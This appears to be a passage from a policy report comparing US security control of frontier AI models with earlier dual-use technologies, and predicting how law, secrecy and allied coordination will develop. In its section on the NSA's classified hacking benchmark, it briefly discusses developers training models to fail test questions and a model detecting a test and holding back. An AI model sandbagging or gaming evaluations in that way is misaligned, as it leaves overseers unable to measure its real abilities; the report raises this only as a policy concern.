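The FTC kept its role and no security agency took over its work, so this is not a transfer from consumer protection. Commerce gained something close to an added veto, because it used a security power to stop the sale of a consumer product. The NSA gained only a formal say, because it can label a model as dangerous but cannot stop its release.

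The overall change is best described as a move toward White House control. White House officials told a civilian testing office what not to publish, helped run it, and kept the new review rules private. They also put an intelligence chief and a consumer regulator in charge of the same task force. The main exception is the June letter, which Lutnick signed, although Bessent and others were involved in the events around it.

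Congress could settle the matter by law, but neither the Remote Access Security Act nor the FRONTIER Act appears to have passed by early December. Since the repeal of the Diffusion Rule in November, there has been no export rule written specifically for frontier models, but Commerce could still send a developer a letter like the one Anthropic received.

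## What the precedents predict about legal instruments

In the seven earlier cases, security agencies gained power over very different products, but officials often used similar legal instruments in a similar order. The first table compares who gained power and how.

| Technology | Who gained power | Trigger | Main instruments | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption standards | NSA, over the civilian standards office | Protecting government data and keeping foreign messages readable | Presidential directive, then a memorandum | By Congress in 1987, though the 1989 memorandum undid part of this |
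| Encryption exports | NSA, through State and then Commerce | Keeping foreign messages readable | Munitions list, then dual-use list | Mostly, in 2000 |
| Imaging satellites | Defense and State, beside Commerce | Pictures as sharp as spy satellites' | Licence conditions, purchases, requests | Partly, in 2020 |
| Communications satellites | State, replacing Commerce | Advice that could improve Chinese missiles | Act of Congress | By Congress, in 2013 |
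| Spyware | Commerce, State, Treasury and six senior officials | Hacking of officials, journalists and activists | Entity List, executive order, visa bans, sanctions | Partly, in 2025 |
| Drones and routers | Pentagon and other security agencies, through the FCC | Distrust of Chinese makers, dependence on imports | Purchasing bans, Covered List | No, but with many exemptions |
| Personal data and apps | Justice, Commerce and CFIUS | Foreign access to Americans' data | Forced sales, a data rule, the TikTok law | No, but with little enforcement |
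| Frontier AI | Commerce, the NSA and the White House | Models' hacking ability | Voluntary review, a letter to one company | Commerce withdrew the letter after 18 days |

The second covers the checks on that power and the effect on consumers.

| Technology | What stayed secret | Who heard appeals | Other countries | Ordinary consumer harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption standards | Reasons for design choices | Cabinet secretaries, in disputes between agencies | No formal part | Standards that served users poorly |
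| Encryption exports | Reasons for some refusals | No independent body | Wassenaar members tightened some rules in 1998 | Weaker encryption at home |
| Imaging satellites | Details of the 2026 request | Nobody, for requests | A few made similar deals | Civilian customers lost pictures |
| Communications satellites | Little, since Congress acted openly | No court, for licences | European makers sold around the rules | Hardly affected |
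| Spyware | Assessments of products | Officials, and courts for sanctions | 21 governments first endorsed a voluntary code | Victims still rely on private researchers |
| Drones and routers | Much of the evidence on Chinese makers | Officials for exemptions, courts for the Pentagon blacklist | None joined, and allies' products face the ban too | Privacy and old routers' flaws unchanged |
| Personal data and apps | Reasons for the Grindr sale | Courts, for TikTok | No joint rule | Brokers still sell data at home |
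| Frontier AI | Benchmark, review rules, evidence for the letter | No stated route | Britain tests some models with the US | Left to the FTC |

Four patterns in the choice of legal instruments are worth testing. The counts below leave out frontier AI so that it can serve as a check on the patterns, but the check is weak because anyone looking for patterns in December 2026 already knows what happened to AI. Predictions about 2027 and later are fairer tests.

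### Old powers before new laws

In four of the seven cases, officials stretched an existing power before Congress wrote a law for the technology. They used patent law against private cryptographers and arms export law against commercial software. The Commerce Department added spyware firms to a list meant for weapons proliferators, and Trump tried to use emergency powers against TikTok four years before Congress passed a law.

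Both satellite cases count against the pattern. Congress passed a law on private imaging satellites before any had flown, and it moved export licensing of communications satellites to the State Department by statute. The drone case is mixed. The FCC used a law about communications networks to ban foreign models, but Congress had already passed laws aimed at Chinese drones.

Frontier AI has followed the pattern so far. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers report their safety tests, although the White House was also considering new legislation (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Commerce relied on a 2018 export law for its letter to Anthropic.

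If the pattern holds, any new binding federal restriction on a frontier model before the end of 2027 will rest on a law passed before 2023. A restriction under a statute written for such models would refute this prediction. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that the act was still waiting for a committee vote in August. Its chances may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take the majority. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, describes one coalition's hope that the new majority will pay more attention to consumer protection.

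### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let the Commerce Department control *remote access*, a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. The commerce secretary would first have to find that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

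Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act talked mostly about chips. Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the argument as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). But the bill covers any item under the export law, including software, so it would weaken one of the main objections to the Anthropic letter, that using a model on the company's own servers is not an export.

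The bill's definition uses the phrase "a foreign person" and names no countries, although another supporter, Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the bill concerned users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The definition would cover a lawyer in Toronto, and apparently also a Brazilian student in Ohio who uses a server in Virginia.

The bill would do little to protect companies from arbitrary decisions. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but it would not need their approval, and the bill does not clearly require it to tell them about a letter sent to one company. The bill also gives companies no new way to appeal.

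The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it there in August. Senator David McCormick's companion bill had gone to the same committee in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. On December 3, 2026, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed including a set of chip export bills in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

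*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the package includes language backed by McCormick on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. If Congress passes only that language, the law will cover rented chips but not foreigners' use of hosted models.

Commerce did not wait for Congress. Under a rule issued in November, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply a lot of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, gives the threshold as 12 million on the government's scale of processing performance. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly

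12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The rule controls the shipment of the chips, so Commerce did not have to reverse the position it had held since 2009, that renting a computer is not an export. This was another case of an agency stretching an old power while a new law was pending.

### Exceptions for trusted users

A broad control is quick to write, but it soon causes trouble for allies, contractors and other people the government never meant to stop. Officials then make exceptions. Three of the seven cases fit:

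- **Encryption exports:** banks and foreign subsidiaries of American firms got easier treatment.
- **Spyware:** security researchers won exemptions from the control on intrusion software.
- **Drones and routers:** the Pentagon exempted some drones within about two weeks of the ban.

The satellite cases did not follow the pattern. Congress freed most communications satellites by repealing the restriction, and the 2020 rule on imaging satellites depends on what competitors sell rather than who the buyer is. The other two cases do not test the pattern, since the encryption standards did not restrict users in this way and the data rule had exemptions from the start.

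For AI, there is fairly good evidence that relief tends to go to trusted users first. The Diffusion Rule created three new licence exceptions, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. But relief sometimes goes to everyone at once, as when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended a rule on affiliates of listed companies for a year in November 2025.

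The prediction is that if the government imposes a broad restriction on a frontier model before the end of 2027, it will exempt named partners within 90 days. This prediction is wrong if such a restriction stays in place for more than 90 days without those exemptions.

### Purchasing bans before market bans

The government stopped buying or using four products itself before it restricted them in the American market:

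| Product | Federal purchase or use | American market |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky antivirus | 2017 | 2024 |
| Huawei equipment | 2018 | 2022 |
| DJI drones | 2017, starting with the Army | 2025 |
| TikTok | 2022 | 2024 |

Foreign home routers and, apparently, connected cars are counterexamples, because the government restricted sales to the general public from the start. Encryption, satellites and Pegasus never faced a general ban on sale to Americans, so they are not evidence for or against the pattern.

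Chinese AI models seem to be at the purchasing stage. In April 2025 a House committee urged banning federal agencies and contractors from buying them (Gizmodo, *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*). On November 20, 2026, House chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their 12 recommendations include barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

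The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to Huawei equipment and DJI drones, which were cheap, worked well enough and spread before Washington acted. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

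That is a good reason to act early. A ban covering federal contract work would keep models with possible hidden behaviour out of government systems. But the investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and the ban would apply to such companies only when they worked for the government. It also would not stop attacks like the break-ins at South Korean banks that the chairmen cite, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

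The pattern predicts that by the end of 2027 there will be a general ban on federal agencies buying Chinese models, but not on American companies using them. The prediction would be wrong if a market-wide ban came first.

### Reporting duties and prohibitions

The idea that reporting duties outlast prohibitions comes mainly from the history of encryption controls. Exporters still report to the government 26 years after most of them stopped needing permission, and the voluntary review of cryptography papers outlasted the secrecy orders. Communications satellites are a counterexample, since the ban on launching them in China is still in force. The other four cases are too recent or too mixed to count.

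AI has not followed the pattern so far. The reporting duty Biden imposed on AI developers lasted less than 15 months, while the unenforced control on model weights lasted 22 months. This may be because encryption companies got permission to export in return for reporting, while AI developers got nothing.

Recent proposals would test this explanation. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models, which would offer developers little in return (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The Chip Security Act, part of the defence package, would require location tracking or inventory checks for chips sold abroad. This duty looks more durable because it comes with sales that chipmakers want to make.

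For frontier models, the equivalent would be developers giving the government test results in return for the freedom to sell abroad. The prediction is that developers will still be providing these results at the end of 2028, and that no general licence requirement for foreign users will be in force. A lasting licence requirement or an end to the testing would refute this prediction.

### Which precedent fits which kind of AI

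A hosted model such as Fable runs on its developer's servers, and only a few companies make models that capable. The closest precedent is imaging satellites, which also have few operators and whose customers receive pictures without controlling the satellite. An operator can cut off a customer overnight, as Ukraine found in 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the government of the country where a model is made can withdraw access within days, even from allies. Controls on hosted models should therefore work better than the encryption controls did, and officials will often need only to make a request.

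**Open weights** are more like published encryption code, because nobody can recall them. Restricting their publication would also raise the free speech question that Daniel Bernstein's case left open. The chairmen's comparison with DJI fits them less well, because a drone depends on its maker for updates, while a company can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending anything to China. Hidden behaviour in the model would still be a danger.

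Export law can also apply to what a model writes. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests of models from four American developers. When asked plain questions, every model produced information in at least one weapons category that probably needed an arms licence. The 2013 control on intrusion software is the best precedent, because it also turned ordinary technical conversations into exports. An expert can take hours to decide whether one answer is controlled.

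AI also changes much faster than the earlier technologies. In July 2026 American and British testers tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on 41 known flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged twenty such break-ins. By September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had reported that another Chinese open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The tests differed, so comparing them does not give an exact measure of the pace.

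Congress took fourteen years to undo its transfer of satellite export controls, which would be far too slow for a rule about a particular level of AI capability. The 2020 satellite rule, which loosens as foreign competitors catch up, is a better guide. Export law already lets Commerce lift a control when foreigners sell something comparable, but Just Security points out that officials must assess each item separately.

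### Technologies that stayed civilian

This report compares the seven earlier cases because security agencies got involved in all of them. The cases can therefore show what tends to happen after security agencies get involved, but not how often they get involved with a dual-use technology. Medicines, which stayed largely under civilian control, are a useful check.

In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power to seize a medicine for being unsafe, so it acted on the grounds that the label was false. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one did not. The next year Congress required evidence of safety before a medicine could be sold. Civilian regulators, like security agencies, stretch old powers before a new law passes. The ban on selling medicines without FDA clearance has lasted, which is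 more evidence that prohibitions do not always fade.

Botulinum toxin is one of the deadliest substances known and, in tiny doses, the active ingredient in Botox. Laboratories that hold dangerous amounts must register with the government, and the FBI checks the backgrounds of people who handle it, but the FDA still decides whether Botox can be sold as a medicine. A similar arrangement for AI might give security officials a say over unreleased models with few safeguards, while a civilian office oversaw the public versions.

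The FDA may have kept its role because it was already reviewing medicines before sale when bioterrorism became a major concern. The FTC had no such power over AI models. That is an argument for a civilian review system like the one in the FRONTIER Act, but review power does not guarantee that an agency will keep its role. Commerce was already licensing communications satellites when Congress took the job away after the 1998 scandal.

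## What the precedents predict about secrecy

Officials in these cases kept four kinds of things secret, on different legal grounds.

| What is secret | Legal basis | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Classified evidence | The president's authority over national security information | The full 1978 study of DES, the Pentagon's evidence on DJI, spyware assessments, the NSA's AI benchmark |
| Unpublished rules | Exemptions from the Administrative Procedure Act, or none needed if a scheme is voluntary | Some encryption export practices, the AI review framework of August 2026 |
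| Confidential files on companies | Confidentiality clauses in the export, foreign investment and defence production laws | Encryption licences, the Grindr review, the 2024 survey of AI developers |
| Knowledge that private people may not share | Patent law, or a promise the person made | The 1978 secrecy orders and, apparently, the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 |

Keeping files confidential is the easiest kind of secrecy to defend, because it largely protects the companies. A chipmaker does not want competitors to read its licence applications, and the 2018 export control law forbids the Commerce Department to release them unless the secretary decides that doing so is in the national interest. The White House text of Executive Order 14409 also sets confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements for the government's access to a developer's model.

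Unpublished rules are much harder to justify, because people are expected to follow them. In the mid-1990s officials generally licensed strong encryption for banks' internal messages and for American firms' foreign subsidiaries. The National Research Council listed this practice among the "informal noncodified exemptions". A company had to know about it or hire a lawyer who did.

Bars on speech are the most intrusive restrictions, but the patent law behind the 1978 orders usefully limits each secrecy order to one year. The government has to renew the order to keep the inventor silent for longer.

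### What courts do with secret evidence

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese executives, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy training area. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment, objected, and in September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies. The government did not show Ralls its evidence. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp v CFIUS May Provide a Peek* explains that the government typically shared no evidence with foreign investors, even if it was unclassified.

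The law barred courts from reviewing the president's action. The D.C. Circuit (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that it could not judge whether the purchase threatened national security or whether a forced sale was the right response, but held that it could review how the president had reached the decision. Ralls owned the wind farm companies under Oregon law, and the Constitution does not let the government take property without due process. Ralls was therefore entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the president decided, but had no right to see the classified evidence.

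The court relied on its earlier cases about foreign terrorist organisations. In those cases, judges could review whether a group was foreign and engaged in terrorism, but not the secretary of state's finding that it threatened national security. One group had won the right to see the unclassified evidence even though the property at stake was a small bank account.

A lower court then ordered CFIUS to give Ralls its unclassified information and findings, consider the company's written reply and send the president an updated recommendation, as *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls* describes. The government produced the documents, but Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* notes that the litigation had not changed the decision to make Ralls sell.

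A judge is due to examine the classified evidence against DJI, which the company may never see. The Supreme Court, by contrast, decided TikTok's case on public evidence alone. That approach is fairer, but it works only when the public evidence is strong enough to decide the case.

*Ralls* may not help AI developers much. Contracts can count as property, so Anthropic could have argued that the June export letter took away the value of its contracts with customers. But courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, and the government would probably argue that Anthropic had lost nothing it owned. The NSA's "covered frontier model" label would be even harder to challenge, because it does not by itself take anything from the developer. The executive order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, although it cannot remove constitutional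 rights.

### Should the AI benchmark be classified?

The NSA's benchmark measures how well a model can hack. The case for classifying it is that publication would teach attackers, reveal the government's methods and let developers game the results.

A realistic hacking test contains software flaws and ways to exploit them, so publishing it would help criminals if some of those flaws are still unrepaired. That is a sound reason to keep the questions secret, but not the scores. The reason is weaker when the flaws are already public, like the 41 browser flaws that American and British testers used on Kimi K3.

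The concern about methods is also reasonable. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. This justifies keeping the tests from adversaries, but not from every outside expert. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The director must consult other officials, but they all work for the same administration.

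A developer that had the test questions could train a dangerous model to fail them, keeping it below the threshold for review. Secret questions make this much harder, but the rules can still be public. Many professional examiners publish the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. A developer that knew the threshold might aim just below it, but if it did so by making its model worse at hacking, the policy would have reduced the risk as intended.

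Smaller developers have the strongest complaint about secret rules. Hickok points out that they cannot learn what the threshold is, how officials chose it or whether officials apply it consistently, while companies that take part will presumably learn how their own models scored. A start-up that doesn't know the threshold has to guess whether its next model will need a review before it can promise customers a launch date. Even the companies that take part may not see their scores, because the order tells agencies to share assessments only "as appropriate".

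Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, argues that developers can decline the programme but "can't decline the label", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. That is true of a model on public sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer, but less clearly true of an unreleased model, which the NSA can't test unless the developer hands it over.

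The encryption debate of the 1990s is the best evidence on how much secrecy such a policy needs. The government's side often relied on classified information that its critics could not see. Thirteen of the 16 members of the National Research Council's committee on encryption policy had security clearances, and the committee included a former deputy director of the NSA. The cleared members concluded that classified material often mattered in specific operations, but that people could understand encryption policy and decide in general how it should change without seeing that material. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* quotes the committee's conclusion that public consensus and government secrecy about information security in the private sector are "largely incompatible".

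The committee's finding supports publishing the kinds of ability the NSA tests for, roughly where the threshold lies, who decides and how a developer can object, none of which would help someone hack into a power company. It does not show that the NSA should publish its test questions, because the committee was judging a policy and a hacking test is closer to an operation.

### Deeks's double black box

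Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, makes a broader argument in *The Double Black Box*, a 2025 book about security agencies' own use of AI. According to Patel's (2025) review, the book's central thesis is that this use combines two kinds of opacity. The public cannot see inside national security programmes, and AI systems are hard to understand. Outsiders therefore can't check what an agency is doing with an AI system, and the agency's staff may not know why the system gave a particular answer.

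Just Security's *The Double Black Box* adds that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink, and that outsiders with different aims help correct both.

The argument also applies to the NSA's testing of models. If a model fails to break into a practice network, it may lack the skill, or it may have detected the test and held back, and the testers may be unable to tell which. Publishing the test would not explain how the model works, but it would let outside researchers repeat the test and look for errors in the result, which they cannot do while it is classified.

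Several remedies would keep the sensitive material classified:

- **Cleared outside assessors.** The Federation of American Scientists suggests federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, with federal agencies keeping the final decision. The centres do not depend on money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency they were checking.
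- **Unclassified summaries.** The order does not require any for Congress, as Hickok notes. A yearly count of models tested, models labelled and disputes with developers would reveal little to an attacker, and would partly make up for the reviews that CAISI was told to stop publishing. The Senate's short summary on DES is a warning about relying on summaries alone, because outsiders had no good way to check it for more than a decade.
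- **Inspectors general.** These internal watchdogs can read classified files and check whether officials followed their own rules. Their independence has limits, since President Trump fired more than a dozen of them in January 2025.
- **Expiry dates.** Classification could lapse unless an official renewed it with reasons, as with secrecy orders on inventions. A good time to reconsider a secret threshold would be when a model that anyone can download passes it.

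An agency could adopt most of these itself, but it could also drop them. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that Congress should set testing standards and make clear who is accountable, and points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent testing authority.

### The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026

Secrecy has a clearer purpose when publishing a flaw would help attackers before anyone could fix it. On December 2, 2026, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not say which cryptography was affected. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption that should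 withstand future quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI, supported the faster transition, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, but he said it was separate from the work on newer encryption methods that Anthropic had published that Monday.

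The case for silence is strong because replacing encryption takes years. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and an American order signed in June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish. If the companies published a working attack now, every hostile government could use it in the meantime. The need for secrecy fades as people stop using the vulnerable algorithms, but not completely, because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, according to the NSA.

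But the secret has been hard to keep. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, without saying that anyone had broken them. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered the bounty for the curve seeds, inferred from that guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256, one of the curves generated from those seeds, was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than most people. The government has confirmed neither account.

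The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) collects these rumours in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* and worries that they will push companies into rushed upgrades that take important systems offline. Cybersecurity Dive's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

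Soghoian also believes that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they speak. If so, the arrangement silences people much as the 1978 secrecy orders did, but without a public order that anyone could challenge. George Davida and Carl Nicolai could show reporters the orders they had received.

The secrecy lacks an end date. Software researchers who find a flaw often give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. That would be far too short here, but the government could name the affected algorithms fairly soon, so that users know what to replace first, and withhold the method for longer. The main objection is that confirming an attack exists would encourage others to look for it, and AI has made looking much easier. But that also means others may well find the attack without any hint. Academics eventually rediscovered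 differential cryptanalysis without AI, despite IBM's long silence.

### Predictions

In these cases, secret rules usually became public sooner than secret reasons. People have to know a rule to follow it, so many people have a copy. Bloomberg published the Anthropic letter within four days, and reporters described the AI review framework within weeks. Reasons can stay with a few officials for much longer. The design criteria for DES stayed secret for nearly two decades, and CFIUS has never explained its decision on Grindr.

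If the pattern holds, the full text of the AI review framework will have been officially released or leaked by the end of 2027. The NSA's test questions will still be classified then and will not have leaked.

The cryptographic discoveries should become public faster than the design rules for DES did, because several companies and at least two governments know about them and other researchers now have a good reason to look for them. By the end of 2027, a government, a company or an independent team will have publicly confirmed which algorithms are affected. If none has, this prediction is wrong, which would suggest that governments can still keep an important mathematical result secret even when private companies discovered it.

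The prediction about courts, based on *Ralls*, is that if a developer challenges a security restriction on its model and a court rules on access to the evidence, the developer will get the unclassified material but not the classified material. A ruling that gave the developer both, or neither, would count against this prediction. It may take years to find out, because the government tends to lift restrictions before judges can rule on them, as it did with Bernstein's encryption code and Anthropic's models.

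## What the precedents predict about international coordination

A government that restricts a technology alone usually loses sales to foreign suppliers, so security officials have good reason to bring other governments along. They have mostly used four kinds of arrangement:

| Arrangement | Members | What one member can block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | 17 allies | Another member's sale of a listed item | Uneven enforcement |
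| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 42 states in 2021, including Russia | Changes to the common lists | Slow to change |
| Voluntary codes, such as the Pall Mall Process's | Any government that signs | Nothing | The worst offenders stay out |
| Intelligence alliances, such as the Five Eyes | A few close allies | The release of its own secrets | Little public scrutiny |

Intelligence partners such as the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) can act fast, as they did when Britain learned of the December 2026 cryptographic discoveries through classified channels. But they cannot use those channels to set public rules for companies.

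### CoCom and its vetoes

CoCom was not based on a treaty and worked from an annex of the US embassy in Paris. If a British firm wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland, Britain had to ask the other members for an exception, and any of them could veto it. The veto mattered because the members made most of the advanced technology that the Soviet bloc wanted.

Enforcement was much weaker, as Galeev and Sastry describe in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. Only the United States controlled the resale of its goods by foreign buyers. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with banned equipment that helped make its submarines quieter. Norway's trade ministry had recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian facility, and Japan's had registered the machines as older models that were not banned. This was the only evasion case that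 drew a strong American response.

Galeev and Sastry still think CoCom broadly worked, and they credit the cooperation of other countries. A dispute in 1982 supports their view that cooperation mattered. President Reagan tried to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline by forbidding European firms to supply equipment made under American licences. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan gave up after about five months.

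### Wassenaar and Russia's veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement has a modest record in the cases examined here. In 1998 its members agreed on encryption limits that the United States largely abandoned within about a year. They took four years to fix the control on intrusion software they adopted in 2013. The arrangement also left licensing to each government, so Italy could approve Hacking Team's exports.

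Consensus is slow even when no government obstructs it. Suppose Japan proposed a control on AI model weights in early 2027. Experts from the member states would negotiate the wording during the year, and the members could adopt the control at their annual meeting in December. Each government would then have to write it into its own law, so exporters would probably not face it until 2028. By then, developers would have released several more generations of models.

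Russia was a founding member because Wassenaar was meant to include former adversaries. As a member, it can veto controls designed to keep technology from its own army. Western governments have complained of Russian obstruction since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but the negotiations are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many proposals Russia has blocked. Russia's membership also makes AI controls awkward to propose, because a government would have to explain to Russian officials which abilities it feared and how to measure them.

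Governments have started working around the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2023 and 2024 several of them, including Britain, France, Spain and Canada, separately adopted nearly identical export controls on quantum computers with 34 or more quantum bits. They gave little public explanation for choosing 34. The United States followed in September 2024 and eased its licensing for countries with equivalent controls. This approach was faster than going through Wassenaar and excluded Russia, but outsiders had no list of which governments had agreed to which controls.

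The United States has less reason to consult its allies about frontier AI than it had about Cold War export controls. Cold War allies made many of the goods on CoCom's lists, so the United States needed their help to keep those goods from the Soviet Union. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from the United States or China. The United States can withhold closed American models without allied help, and no ally can stop China from publishing open ones. The United States still needs the Netherlands and Japan to control chipmaking equipment, so real coordination is more likely there.

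### Did the fear of losing GPS create Galileo and BeiDou?

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is an American military satellite network that anyone can use for free. In 1990 the Pentagon began degrading the civilian signal so that enemies could not aim weapons with it. A civilian receiver's position could be wrong by about 100 metres.

The policy also caused problems for the US government. During the Gulf War, American troops were short of military receivers and used civilian ones, so the Pentagon temporarily stopped degrading the civilian signal. The US Coast Guard later broadcast corrections that removed most of the error for ships. President Clinton ended the policy in May 2000, making civilian receivers up to ten times more accurate, but the military kept the ability to deny the signal in a particular region.

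Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial drove allies and rivals to build their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The dates partly support this.

Europe's case is the strongest. The European Commission proposed Galileo, a civilian-run system, in 1999, when the United States was still degrading the civilian GPS signal. Governments approved the money in March 2002, almost two years after Clinton ended the degradation, so poor accuracy cannot have been their main reason. Jacques Chirac, the French president, warned that Europe would otherwise become a technological "vassal" of the United States. A December 2001 Pentagon letter opposing the project probably strengthened his argument.

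Galileo's supporters also promised jobs and a share of a growing market. But in 2007 the companies that were supposed to help pay for the system would not accept the risk, and European governments funded it themselves. This suggests the governments valued control more than the expected profits, although their aerospace firms received the contracts.

China had even better reason to fear that the United States would deny it GPS. One of its scientists proposed the idea for BeiDou in 1983, and China approved the programme in 1994. Those dates rule out the popular story that China began BeiDou after American interference with GPS made it lose track of missiles fired near Taiwan in 1996. Russia's GLONASS fits the argument least well. The Soviet Union launched the first GLONASS satellite in 1982, when GPS was unfinished, simply because it wanted a military system of its own.

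Most American allies never built an alternative to GPS. Japan's satellites mainly improve GPS reception in its cities. Britain is an especially useful comparison because the European Union shut it out of Galileo's encrypted government service after Brexit. Britain considered building its own system, at an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the plan in 2020.

Fear of being denied access to GPS was an important reason for building Galileo and BeiDou, but it led to duplication only where governments also had a lot of money, an aerospace industry and ambitions as a major power. The duplication had some benefit, because phones now combine signals from several systems. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most users didn't notice because their phones still had GPS.

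### How allies met the June 2026 cut-off

When the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, allied governments had begun to rely on its models to defend against hackers. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that 200 institutions in 15 countries had access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities. Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the cut-off a "wake-up call", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

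French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Five days after the letter, he led talks at the G7 summit in Evian on giving allies access through trusted partners (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also describes attempts at the summit to renegotiate such a scheme. But RUSI says the leaders did not discuss the export order itself and reached no firm conclusion.

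*The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the order was a disputed safety measure and that Washington did not mean to cut Europe off. It says the order affected foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available, and notes that Americans lost the models too. This account of the motive is probably right, but the government cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations before most foreign ones, so allies had good reason to worry about their priority for access.

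### Guarantees, national alternatives and their cost

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments that depend on foreign models to negotiate guarantees like those used for energy and defence supplies. Under these guarantees, the United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies first, exempt their essential users and offer a remedy when it cut someone off. They also want these countries to store a capable open-weight model at home as a fallback, with enough computing power to run it.

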